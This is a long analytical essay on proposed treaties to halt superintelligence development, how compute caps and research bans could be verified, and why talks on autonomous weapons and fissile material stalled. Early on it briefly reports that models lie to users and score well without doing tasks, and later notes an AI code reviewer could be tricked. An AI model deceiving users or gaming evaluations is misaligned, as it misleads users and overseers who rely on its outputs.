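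The drafters reply that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be intolerable, since regulators act against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They also point out that companies have not managed to stop their models from lying to users or from finding ways to score well without doing the task, problems that should be easier than aligning a superintelligence. These failures show that current methods are unreliable, but they don't establish how likely extinction is, because developers might fix the problems as they go.

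A more moderate critic might prefer to wait and ban development when the evidence is clearer. Scher and colleagues answer that there may be no clear warning before a dangerous system exists, and that more chips and secret facilities will make a later ban harder to enforce. They are also sceptical of a short pause in which AI systems would solve the alignment problem, because early systems might not be good enough at the research and better ones might not be trustworthy. These are reasons not to rely on a later ban, but waiting has some value, because governments may learn that the limit they would have set was in the wrong place.

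Another alternative is to strengthen society's defences against the threats AI makes possible, as people have done with most dangerous technologies. The drafters think this will fail for at least some threats, such as engineered diseases, because attacking is so much cheaper than defending. In areas where defenders would eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could still have the advantage for a while.

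### Lost benefits

The ban would give up large benefits if advanced AI is as useful as its developers hope. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the technology would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Common Dreams. The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models and would encourage specialised research in fields such as drug discovery. But Scher and colleagues accept that it would forgo useful capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Its cap is also below the compute used to train many existing models, so new companies could not train ordinary competitors to those models.

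Whether a treaty is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the risk. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that more capable AI would save five million lives a year through better medicine, and that a treaty delays it by 20 years. The delay would then lead to 100 million deaths. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the treaty would have to lower the chance of human extinction by 1.25 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation. Someone who puts that chance at 10 percent should therefore accept a treaty that removes more than an eighth of the risk, but someone who puts it at 1 percent should reject even a treaty that removes all of it.

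The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would favour the ban. It also assumes that a halt lowers the risk instead of postponing it. If alignment researchers made no progress in those 20 years, perhaps because the treaty kept them from studying more capable models, people would face the same danger at the end and would have lost the benefits. Scher and colleagues want the halt to give alignment researchers more time, but they do not show that researchers could solve the problem without studying more advanced systems.

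### Whether a treaty can define its target

A treaty against superintelligence would prohibit something nobody has seen, whereas everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion. Under the MIRI draft's definition, a system qualifies if it could destroy humanity, which inspectors cannot test directly. Miotti's definition would need an agreed list of domains and a standard of human performance for each. Governments also disagree about the word. Trump has ordered American officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, so officials in Washington might read a ban on superintelligence as a ban on all AI.

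The drafters answer that the definition hardly matters in practice, because the enforceable rule is the compute threshold. An inspector would only have to establish how much computation the developer had used and whether it had permission. This is a good answer for large training runs. The October appeal has no such rule, so it would need much more work before states could sign it as a treaty.

The compute cap covers many models that are not superintelligent, and it could miss a superintelligence that needed less compute. The research ban in Scher and colleagues' draft is vaguer, applying to work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence. Researchers cannot know in advance what that covers, so the technical body would in effect decide case by case. The Sanders bill has a similar problem, since the scope of its pause depends largely on which systems count as advanced.

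A treaty could instead prohibit particular methods or capabilities. Casar said that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Prohibiting this would address the danger more directly than counting operations. However, companies already use AI to write code and run experiments, so negotiators would have to specify how much human involvement was enough.

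### Scientific freedom

Restrictions on research could affect people who have no interest in superintelligence. Suppose a hospital finds a way to train its diagnostic model with a tenth of the usual data. If the method works only on X-ray images, it is probably legal. If it works equally well on any kind of data, the MIRI draft might forbid the hospital to publish it or even develop it further. The draft provides secure channels for reporting and containing such accidental discoveries. These channels would help protect the treaty, but they would not protect the hospital's research.

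Scher and colleagues note that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential to the most advanced work. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. A restriction meant for the companies' staff would probably make many conference attendees uncertain about what they could teach or publish.

The drafters cite the United States' Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. The Act is a precedent for restricting knowledge, but courts have not settled whether it is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a publication from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Nuclear weapon design is also a much narrower subject than methods for training AI, which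 have many peaceful uses.

In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on voluntary guidelines for genetic engineering that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. They accepted limits because they were unsure they could contain the results, a concern similar to the one about AI. But their guidelines covered particular experiments, whereas the MIRI draft would stop progress on a whole field's central question.

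Without some limit on research, however, the cap would fail on roughly the schedule in the table above. Opponents of the research ban therefore have to accept a treaty that works for only a few years, or find another way to keep advances in efficiency from undermining the cap. A temporary treaty might still be worth having if governments used the time well.

### Who would keep the advantage

A ban on new models would protect the companies and countries that already have the best ones. Under the MIRI draft, a company could keep running a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while a new competitor could not train one with more than 10²⁴. Miotti's treaty would remove that advantage by banning the possession and use of the larger models too. But businesses depend on some of these models, so the treaty would be far more disruptive, and people have already downloaded many others, so it would be partly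 unenforceable.

Among governments, the United States and China would have most of the power. They would be the initial members of the Executive Council, which could change the treaty's rules only if both agreed. A French laboratory that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, well below the cap, would need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector. Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips. Governments that want their own AI industries could object to this arrangement as discriminatory, as India did to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

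Unlike the nuclear powers, though, the United States and China would not be exempt from the main prohibition. They would have to stop their own companies from training above the cap, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead. Other countries could keep using chips and existing models if they joined, and might later get seats on the council. The drafters also argue that the present race is the greater threat to equality, because it could leave one company's leaders in control of a superintelligence. This argument is persuasive to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but a government that doubts it will come would see two powerful countries keeping their advantages and gaining a veto over everyone else's research.

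## How breaches could be detected under each kind of prohibition

The MIRI draft would put American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's data centres. A ban on uses would need some way to check what armies and security agencies do with AI. Research on past arms control suggests when governments will accept this kind of verification, and when they would prefer no treaty.

### Why states refuse inspectors

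Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse to let inspectors go anywhere because the inspectors would learn things that help an enemy. Such access would remove the fear of secret cheating, so they think that fear alone does not explain why arms control is rare.

In their model, one state may arm in secret and a rival watches it. Leaving out a discount for time, the first state keeps to a deal if

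[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × W − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects one that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus from avoiding an arms race or war, W is how much better off the cheater is with the new weapons than if caught, and k is the programme's cost. The left side is what the cheater expects to lose, and the right side is the temptation. The bigger the temptation, the higher τ has to be. But the access that raises τ may also reveal so many weaknesses that the rival would gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal. If the lowest useful level of monitoring is above the highest safe one, no deal is possible. When spies and satellites are good enough on their own, states can avoid this problem by agreeing without inspections.

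Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspections thorough enough to rule out hidden weapons could therefore also have revealed how to get past his guards. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because ships that took years to build were hard to hide from spies. They could not agree on limits for armies or aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were.

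The United States and the Soviet Union found a way to limit what inspections revealed under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States had proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of others.

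Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. But they chose the cases rather than sampling all failed talks, so the cases are better evidence that the trade-off can prevent a treaty than of how often it does.

### Telling a weapon from its civilian cousin

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two properties to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies. The first is distinguishability, which is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian versions. It depends on what the two look like, how states develop and deploy them, and how quickly a state can convert one into the other. The second is integration, which is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology can expose unrelated secrets, while inspecting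 a niche one reveals little else.

They coded 24 military technologies on both measures and studied 29 episodes. Rockets and satellites illustrate the effect because they changed in opposite directions. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites, so the two countries could limit missiles without inspections. Early satellites were specialised and easy to identify. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armies and businesses depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

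Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is not widely used. Inspectors who visit a reactor learn little about a country's tanks, and states have accepted intrusive inspections. The worst position is what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely used. The five cases they put there include drones, cyber weapons and biological weapons. Only biological weapons are covered by an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has no inspectors.

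Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the missile agreements, while Vaynman and Volpe think the important change was in the rockets. Both changes probably mattered, because a satellite can tell rockets apart only if its camera is good enough and the rockets look different.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Checking whether a system is military would require access to its inner workings, which states would refuse because they use similar software for many other purposes. They suggest managing what states do instead of what capabilities they have, and watching for the effects of forbidden actions. Other states could then respond only after the damage had occurred.

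This prediction goes beyond their data, which exclude enabling technologies such as electricity and, by their description, AI. It also concerns the line between military and civilian AI, which inspectors would not have to draw under a compute cap because the cap applies to everyone. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point in a footnote on the interwar talks. The powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and spies might then have been able to check compliance, but every country would have had to give up its lorries and tractors.

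The table applies the two papers' ideas to AI. The placements are this section's own and are based on whether outsiders can tell a forbidden act from a permitted one.

| Activity | Can outsiders recognise a breach? | What would close inspection expose? |
|---|---|---|
| Use in a product on public sale | Often, by buying and testing it | Little beyond the product |
| Secret use by an army or security agency | Rarely | Military plans and intelligence targets |
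| Training run as large as today's biggest | They can see the facility, but not what it computes | Commercial methods and other work on the same chips |
| Small training run | Rarely, unless they already know where the chips are | The ordinary business of many firms and universities |
| Algorithm research | Hardly ever | Source code, unpublished ideas and private messages |

### Chips, data centres and electricity

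*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need from the suspected country. Satellites and other national technical means need little or none. Other methods need the country's permission to enter, or special rules on hardware.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The main clue is the cooling equipment. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimate for Grok 4, would occupy about 145,000 chips for 100 days, far too many to hide from a satellite. But 1,000 chips, drawing about one megawatt, would reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. Electricity records might help detect these smaller sites, though many ordinary buildings and factories use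 that much power.

A treaty with such a low cap therefore cannot depend on spotting buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, recommends tracking the chips. This looks feasible for new chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines for printing the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

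Existing chips are the bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, which used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but could match only 15 percent to the facilities that hold them. Epoch was looking for large sites, and governments with spies and search warrants would do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner, and a secret project could break the 10²⁴ cap with a thousand chips.

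Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as a treaty's compute threshold falls. Controlling declared chips is easier, because inspectors who cannot resolve a doubt can have the power cut off. The eight proposals they compared focus more on declared facilities than on hidden ones. Their assessment covers only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles, and does not consider whether consumer graphics chips could also be used to break the rules.

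### Declared training runs

Inspectors monitoring a data centre have to establish what its chips are computing, because a company that runs an existing model for customers could use the same machines to train a new one. Inspectors could compare the developer's declaration with measurements of power and network traffic, or repeat part of the computation to see whether it gives the declared result.

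Governments could start with physical inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates these as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Nobody can yet meet the highest auditing standard in the literature, which includes destructive tests of sample chips and continuous checks for active deception.

Engineers would also have to develop much of the equipment that could replace constant visits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of AI chips without requiring rivals to trust the same processor. Someone would still have to decide whether the recorded work was lawful, and the method does not cover undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of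 verification, with methods ranging from mechanisms on the chips to protection for whistleblowers.

Better monitoring equipment might not make states more willing to accept it. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what data passes between them. The answers could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. Improved analysis helps monitors find violations, but it also helps spies learn more from the same records, perhaps years later. A worried government then restricts the data, which makes its rival more doubtful and gives it a reason to demand more access.

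Daley wants monitoring channels that reveal whether a state has complied and as little else as possible. The 1987 missile sensor did roughly this, but it only had to recognise a physical object of known size. He thinks nobody has yet shown that the same could be done for AI training against a hostile state. Some doubt would remain in any case, and how much to accept is a political judgement, as it was when the Soviet Union and the United States disagreed over whether a test ban should allow three inspections or seven.

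### Products and secret uses

An inspector can test a public product as any customer would. If a treaty prohibited chatbots that give weapons advice, another government could open an account and ask for some, and researchers would probably do so anyway. For models that are not public, MIRI discusses ways to certify evaluations so that one state could rely on another's account of what a model can do.

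Secret uses leave much less to test. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds that detailed rules on mobile devices with AI, such as weapons, face severe political obstacles. A drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that waits for a human command. The owner of a drone that passed inspection could also install the forbidden software after inspectors leave.

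Detecting breaches looks more promising for AI that runs in data centres. Even with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that states could verify rules on both development and deployment in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The estimate depends on governments paying for the equipment and letting rivals install it, which none has yet agreed to do.

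### Researchers and their ideas

A ban on algorithm research is the hardest of these to check with instruments. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so a secret project to advance the frontier would probably need more chips at some point.

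People may be easier to watch than their computers. Scher thinks it reasonable to estimate that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and he lists 28 ways to monitor or dissuade them. Several have precedents. An American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Nuclear inspectors have worked full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Chemical weapons inspectors may interview a facility's staff, and they may inspect any site at short notice if a state asks them to, although none ever has.

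Other items on the list are much less ready. AI systems could review a company's code for forbidden research, but inspectors would need to know that they had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system. Lie detectors are unreliable. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate also applies better to law-abiding people than to a government running its own secret programme.

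If AI systems take over most research, watching people will reveal less. A government could copy an AI system that does research onto hidden machines, where it would have no human colleagues who might report the breach. But closely monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

### How much detection is enough

Monitoring can deter breaches without catching every one. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if others catch it. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, which is negative when p is greater than G ÷ (G + L). With G = 10 and L = 30, the state complies if the chance of detection is above 10 ÷ 40, or 25 percent.

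The detection rates below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Breach | Chance of detection | Average value of cheating | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert use | 10% | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 | Cheat |
| Large training run | 80% | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 30 = −22 | Comply |
| Small training run | 15% | 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 30 = 4 | Cheat |

A harsher penalty can make up for weak detection. At a 10 percent chance of detection, the loss would have to exceed 90 to deter the covert use. But other states might be unwilling to impose such a severe penalty, and the cheater may know it.

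The formula applies only if a state caught cheating loses its gain. Daley warns that if monitors discover a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. The cheater then keeps G even if it is caught and loses L, so cheating is worth G − pL and the chance of detection needed to deter it rises to G ÷ L, or 33 percent. The size of the gain matters even more. If a government believes that a secret run would bring a lasting lead worth 100, it will comply only if the chance of detection is above 77 percent. If it could keep the model after being caught, even certain detection would not deter it, since it would gain 100 and lose 30.

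Coe and Vaynman's limit on safe access can be added to the example by assuming that a government will accept only enough inspection to give a 50 percent chance of catching a large run. That is more than enough when G is 10. When G is 100 and early detection would still stop the project, inspections need a 77 percent chance of catching the run, so no treaty would satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman's model also assumes that monitors never accuse an innocent state. Frequent false alarms would weaken the reason to comply, because a state that complied might be punished anyway.

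### Whether development is easier to verify than use

Supporters of development bans often claim that development is easier to verify than use. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Coe and Vaynman's comparison of two nuclear bans supports this reasoning. Plants that make fissile material are large, few and slow, whereas a state could quickly turn the material into a weapon at any of many military bases. By this analogy, a leading training run would be easier to detect than an army's private use of a finished model.

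The use of a technology is sometimes easier to detect than its development. Doctors could recognise the victims of a gas attack, while the Soviet Union hid an enormous germ weapons programme for years. This can also be true of AI, since testing a chatbot on public sale is far easier than finding an unlawful experiment on eight chips. The MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP would be especially hard to enforce, because 100 chips could reach it in about a month. Some uses also need a lot of computing power, and a system that analysed video from a whole country's cameras might be as visible as a training run.

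How large and open an activity is therefore matters more for detection than whether it counts as development or use. A ban on the largest training runs would be easier to verify than a ban on secret military uses, but a ban on small runs or algorithm research might well be harder.

Training runs may become harder to detect as developers need less compute for training and rely more on compute when the model is used. If training efficiency keeps tripling each year, a developer could match a 145,000-chip run with about 10,000 chips after roughly two and a half years. Satellites might then miss the facility, and detection would depend on whether governments had kept track of the chips.

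## Why talks on autonomous weapons and fissile material stalled

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which produced the protocol on blinding lasers. These talks are the longest attempt to write a treaty on a use of AI. An older proposal, to end the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons, has barely reached negotiations. Both proposals have broad support and are discussed in forums that decide by consensus, so supporters often blame the consensus rule. The objecting governments' own reasons suggest that the rule is only part of the explanation.

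### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish news channel Anews explains. Such a weapon doesn't have to contain AI, and a drone whose operator chooses every target by remote control is not autonomous.

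The CCW's members left the details to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which also had to work by consensus. The group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), its draft as of that December, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". It includes such weapons even if a person has set the parameters of the target or an army uses them only to damage objects.

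If a commander orders a drone to search a valley for two hours and destroy any tank it finds, the drone is an autonomous weapon. The commander has chosen the place, time and type of target, but the drone identifies the tanks and selects which to attack. If the commander instead picks out a column of three tanks for the drone to hit, it probably is not an autonomous weapon. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded a similar distinction on 4 September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

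In den Bosch also recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had declined to base it on a system's purpose or main function. So a government cannot avoid the definition by claiming that it designed a weapon for something else, as it might under the blinding laser protocol. But the definition also covers a ship's gun with an automatic mode that its crew never uses. States could accept such a broad definition because it does not prohibit anything by itself.

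### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of a treaty favour two tiers, with a ban on the worst autonomous weapons and rules for the others. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) proposes banning weapons that by their nature operate without "meaningful human control", such as those whose learning algorithms make their effects unpredictable. It also proposes banning weapons that identify people as targets from data such as weight, heat or sound. States would have to make sure that people kept control of all other autonomous weapons.

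The experts' draft has the same structure but bans much less. It prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. It also prohibits the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as that law requires. Armies already may not lawfully use such weapons, so this part of the draft mostly applies existing law to a new technology. That can still be useful, and Scharre and Lamberth point out that states have sometimes singled out particular weapons for special restraint even though general rules already covered them.

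Under the second tier, states should also limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. Among other measures, they should be able to deactivate the weapon in time. These measures suit a ship that has to shoot down a dozen incoming missiles in less than a minute. Its crew could not approve each shot, but they could switch the system on only under attack and restrict it to fast objects approaching the ship.

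### Human control and development

Nearly every government agrees that people should control autonomous weapons, but they disagree about what that requires. Control could mean that a person approves each target, supervises the weapon and can stop it, or only sets its limits beforehand. The November 2024 draft prohibited autonomous weapons operating without "context-appropriate" human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025, the draft no longer contained that ban and described such control as "needed" to comply with the law.

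American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours in September 2026 on amendments that removed a requirement for a person to check AI-identified targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Türkiye stated for the record that it does not read the remaining references to control as requiring constant human control or setting any standard beyond existing law.

The dispute over development was shorter. The December draft would have had states refrain from manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law, except for small numbers for training and countermeasures. On 3 September 2026 In den Bosch deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria's delegate, dealt with manufacturing. It was probably a later version of the same rule. In den Bosch explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied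 a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. The United Nations' transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records the exchange. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text over it.

Human Rights Watch wants a ban on development and production as well as use, and cites the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and chemical weapons as precedents. India answers that rules should not impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technology. A ban limited to weapons that cannot be used lawfully should do little harm to civilian research. But the same navigation and image recognition software can guide a delivery drone or a weapon, and armies can add the autonomous mode late in development. A ban on development and production would therefore have to distinguish clearly between adapting civilian technology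 and building a forbidden weapon.

### The agreed elements and the October vote

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The following week, In den Bosch presented it at a meeting whose United Nations transcript is titled *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements describe autonomous weapons, confirm that humanitarian law applies to them, and require control and human judgement to ensure compliance. They also set out measures on reducing risks during a weapon's life and on responsibility and accountability. The experts recommended that the CCW's review conference endorse these elements "without prejudging" what kind of instrument they might go into.

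The group reached consensus partly by leaving things out. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. The United States also wanted more work on modified weapons and on how existing law applies.

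More than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, had already said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 163 states supported a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. In the previous year's resolution, which 156 states supported, the UN General Assembly only asked the CCW's members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". These votes show wide support, but they were not binding, and the CCW's 128 parties still had to agree on a mandate.

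### The November conference

On 22 October, 50 states, including Ireland, France and Germany, asked for a strict negotiating mandate. They wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a blog summary of a Guardian report. The United States proposed a five-year period instead, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

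When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia objected to the European Union and civil society organisations participating as observers, which forced delegates to keep talking informally. They finished before dawn on 21 November, after an all-night session. The resulting mandate gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 they will recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker.

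The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are reasonable, because the new mandate is to produce an instrument rather than only elements of one, but every state keeps its veto over what the instrument contains and whether it will be binding.

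Press accounts differ on which countries stalled the autonomous weapons talks. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opposing binding commitments. The summary of CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) names only the United States and Russia. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian's reporting, quotes diplomats who thought Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith while the Americans looked for a text everyone could accept.

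The evidence is strongest against Russia, whose procedural objections appear in several accounts. The United States also resisted a binding mandate but seems to have been more cooperative about reaching a weaker one. The accounts contain little about what Israel did at the talks. It is difficult to apportion blame more precisely because, when decisions require consensus, one government's open objection lets others that dislike the proposal stay quiet. The result doesn't show whether the United States would have accepted a stronger mandate if Russia had. The Guardian's list of opponents, as relayed by Antena 3 and RBC-Ukraine, also includes France and Germany, but both had backed the October call for negotiations. France had told the September meeting that it could support a negotiating mandate, and by November it was promoting a mix of binding and non-binding rules.

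### The objectors' reasons

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that humanitarian law already applied fully to weapons with AI. He saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could do less harm than other weapons. He said human control was necessary, but that each state should decide how to exercise it.

The strongest argument against a treaty is that if an autonomous weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians better than a frightened young soldier does, requiring more human involvement could lead to more deaths. Humanitarian law already requires commanders to make that distinction, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. Supporters of a treaty reply that outsiders cannot easily check claims about a weapon's accuracy, especially when software behaves differently in battle than in tests. They also doubt that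 existing law is specific enough. A commander may believe that setting a search area is sufficient control, while another government thinks a person must approve each target. Austria warned that different national interpretations could undermine the law.

The American objection was more about timing and legal accuracy. The US delegate wanted a mandate of several years, with more meetings and subgroups for legal and technical questions. He had earlier insisted that the text state existing law correctly, partly because the participating countries belong to different treaties. Türkiye shared this worry. It has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which contains many of the rules on protecting civilians, and did not want agreeing to the elements to count as accepting them as universal law. It also opposed any step towards a binding instrument and any duty to share source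 code or training data.

These concerns could justify careful drafting, but they are weaker reasons not to start negotiating. States can settle the legal wording during negotiations, and a state that dislikes the final protocol can decline to join it. India and Japan had a different concern, that rules made without the major military powers would have little effect or lead to competing sets of rules. This is a better argument for staying in the CCW, although staying gives those powers a great deal of influence over the result.

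### The fissile material treaty

Fissile material, mainly highly enriched uranium and plutonium, can sustain the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb. In 1993 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution calling for a verifiable treaty to ban the production of fissile material for weapons. The task of negotiating it went to the 65-member Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus, a rule that later let India block the test ban treaty there.

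States disagreed from the start about whether the treaty should cover existing stocks of fissile material. In 1995 the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon got around this with a mandate to negotiate a ban on production, under which any delegation could raise the question of stocks during the talks. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998 and achieved little. For several years afterwards, China would not proceed without parallel work on weapons in space. The members agreed on a new programme in May 2009, but Pakistan prevented them from carrying it out and has blocked negotiations since.

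Pakistan objects that a ban on future production would preserve India's larger stock of fissile material. It also objects to a 2008 decision by nuclear suppliers to let India import uranium for civilian reactors, because this leaves more of India's own uranium for weapons. India and the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty want the ban to cover only future production. Many states without nuclear weapons want it to cover existing stocks as well, since otherwise the nuclear powers would give up little. The United States, Russia, Britain and France stopped making material for weapons decades ago and still have large stocks.

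An early ban on producing fissile material favors the country with the larger stock. Suppose one country has enough for 600 bombs, its rival has enough for 200, and each adds enough for 20 more a year. A ban on production today would fix the ratio at three to one. After ten more years of production, the stocks would be enough for 800 and 400 bombs, a ratio of two to one. A treaty that reduced both stocks to 200 would make them equal. The weaker country therefore prefers a treaty on stocks or a delay, while the stronger one prefers a ban on future production as soon as possible.

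In 2010 Brazil suggested a framework treaty with one protocol on future production and another on existing material. The proposal has the same weakness as the promise of a second cloning treaty, since the countries with the largest stocks would have little reason to accept the second protocol once they had the first.

### Landmines and cluster munitions outside the consensus forum

The CCW also covered anti-personnel landmines, and in 1996 its members tightened their rules on mines, requiring for example that they be detectable, but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. Negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, among other changes, and withdrew when it did not get them. That December, 122 states signed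 the Mine Ban Treaty.

Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, were banned in a similar way. The CCW's members failed to agree on a negotiating mandate in 2006. Norway then started separate talks in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. Both treaties forbid developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring the weapons as well as using them. The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither.

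The CCW kept working on cluster munitions, and in 2011 the United States backed a weaker protocol that would have banned only older ones. About 50 states rejected it, partly because they feared it would legitimise weapons the Dublin treaty had already banned. So the consensus rule can also stop a weak treaty from undercutting a strong one.

The landmine ban has had an effect even without the great powers. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and legal trade in mines has almost disappeared. The United States did not join, but it used hardly any mines in the two decades after 1997. The cluster munitions treaty had less influence on countries that did not join. Russia and Ukraine used the weapons after Russia's 2022 invasion, and the United States supplied them to Ukraine.

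### Which explanations fit

The talks stalled mainly because the technology has military value. Those on fissile material also deadlocked because states disagreed about what a treaty should cover. The consensus rule allowed opponents to stop negotiations from starting, but it does not explain why they wanted to. Difficulties with verification and definitions mattered least.

| Case | How the forum decided | Definition | Routine inspections | Result |
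|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Consensus | Agreed | None | Binding protocol, 1995 |
| Landmines | Two-thirds vote | Agreed | None | Binding treaty without several major powers, 1997 |
| Cluster munitions | Vote possible | Agreed after hard bargaining | None | Binding treaty without several major powers, 2008 |
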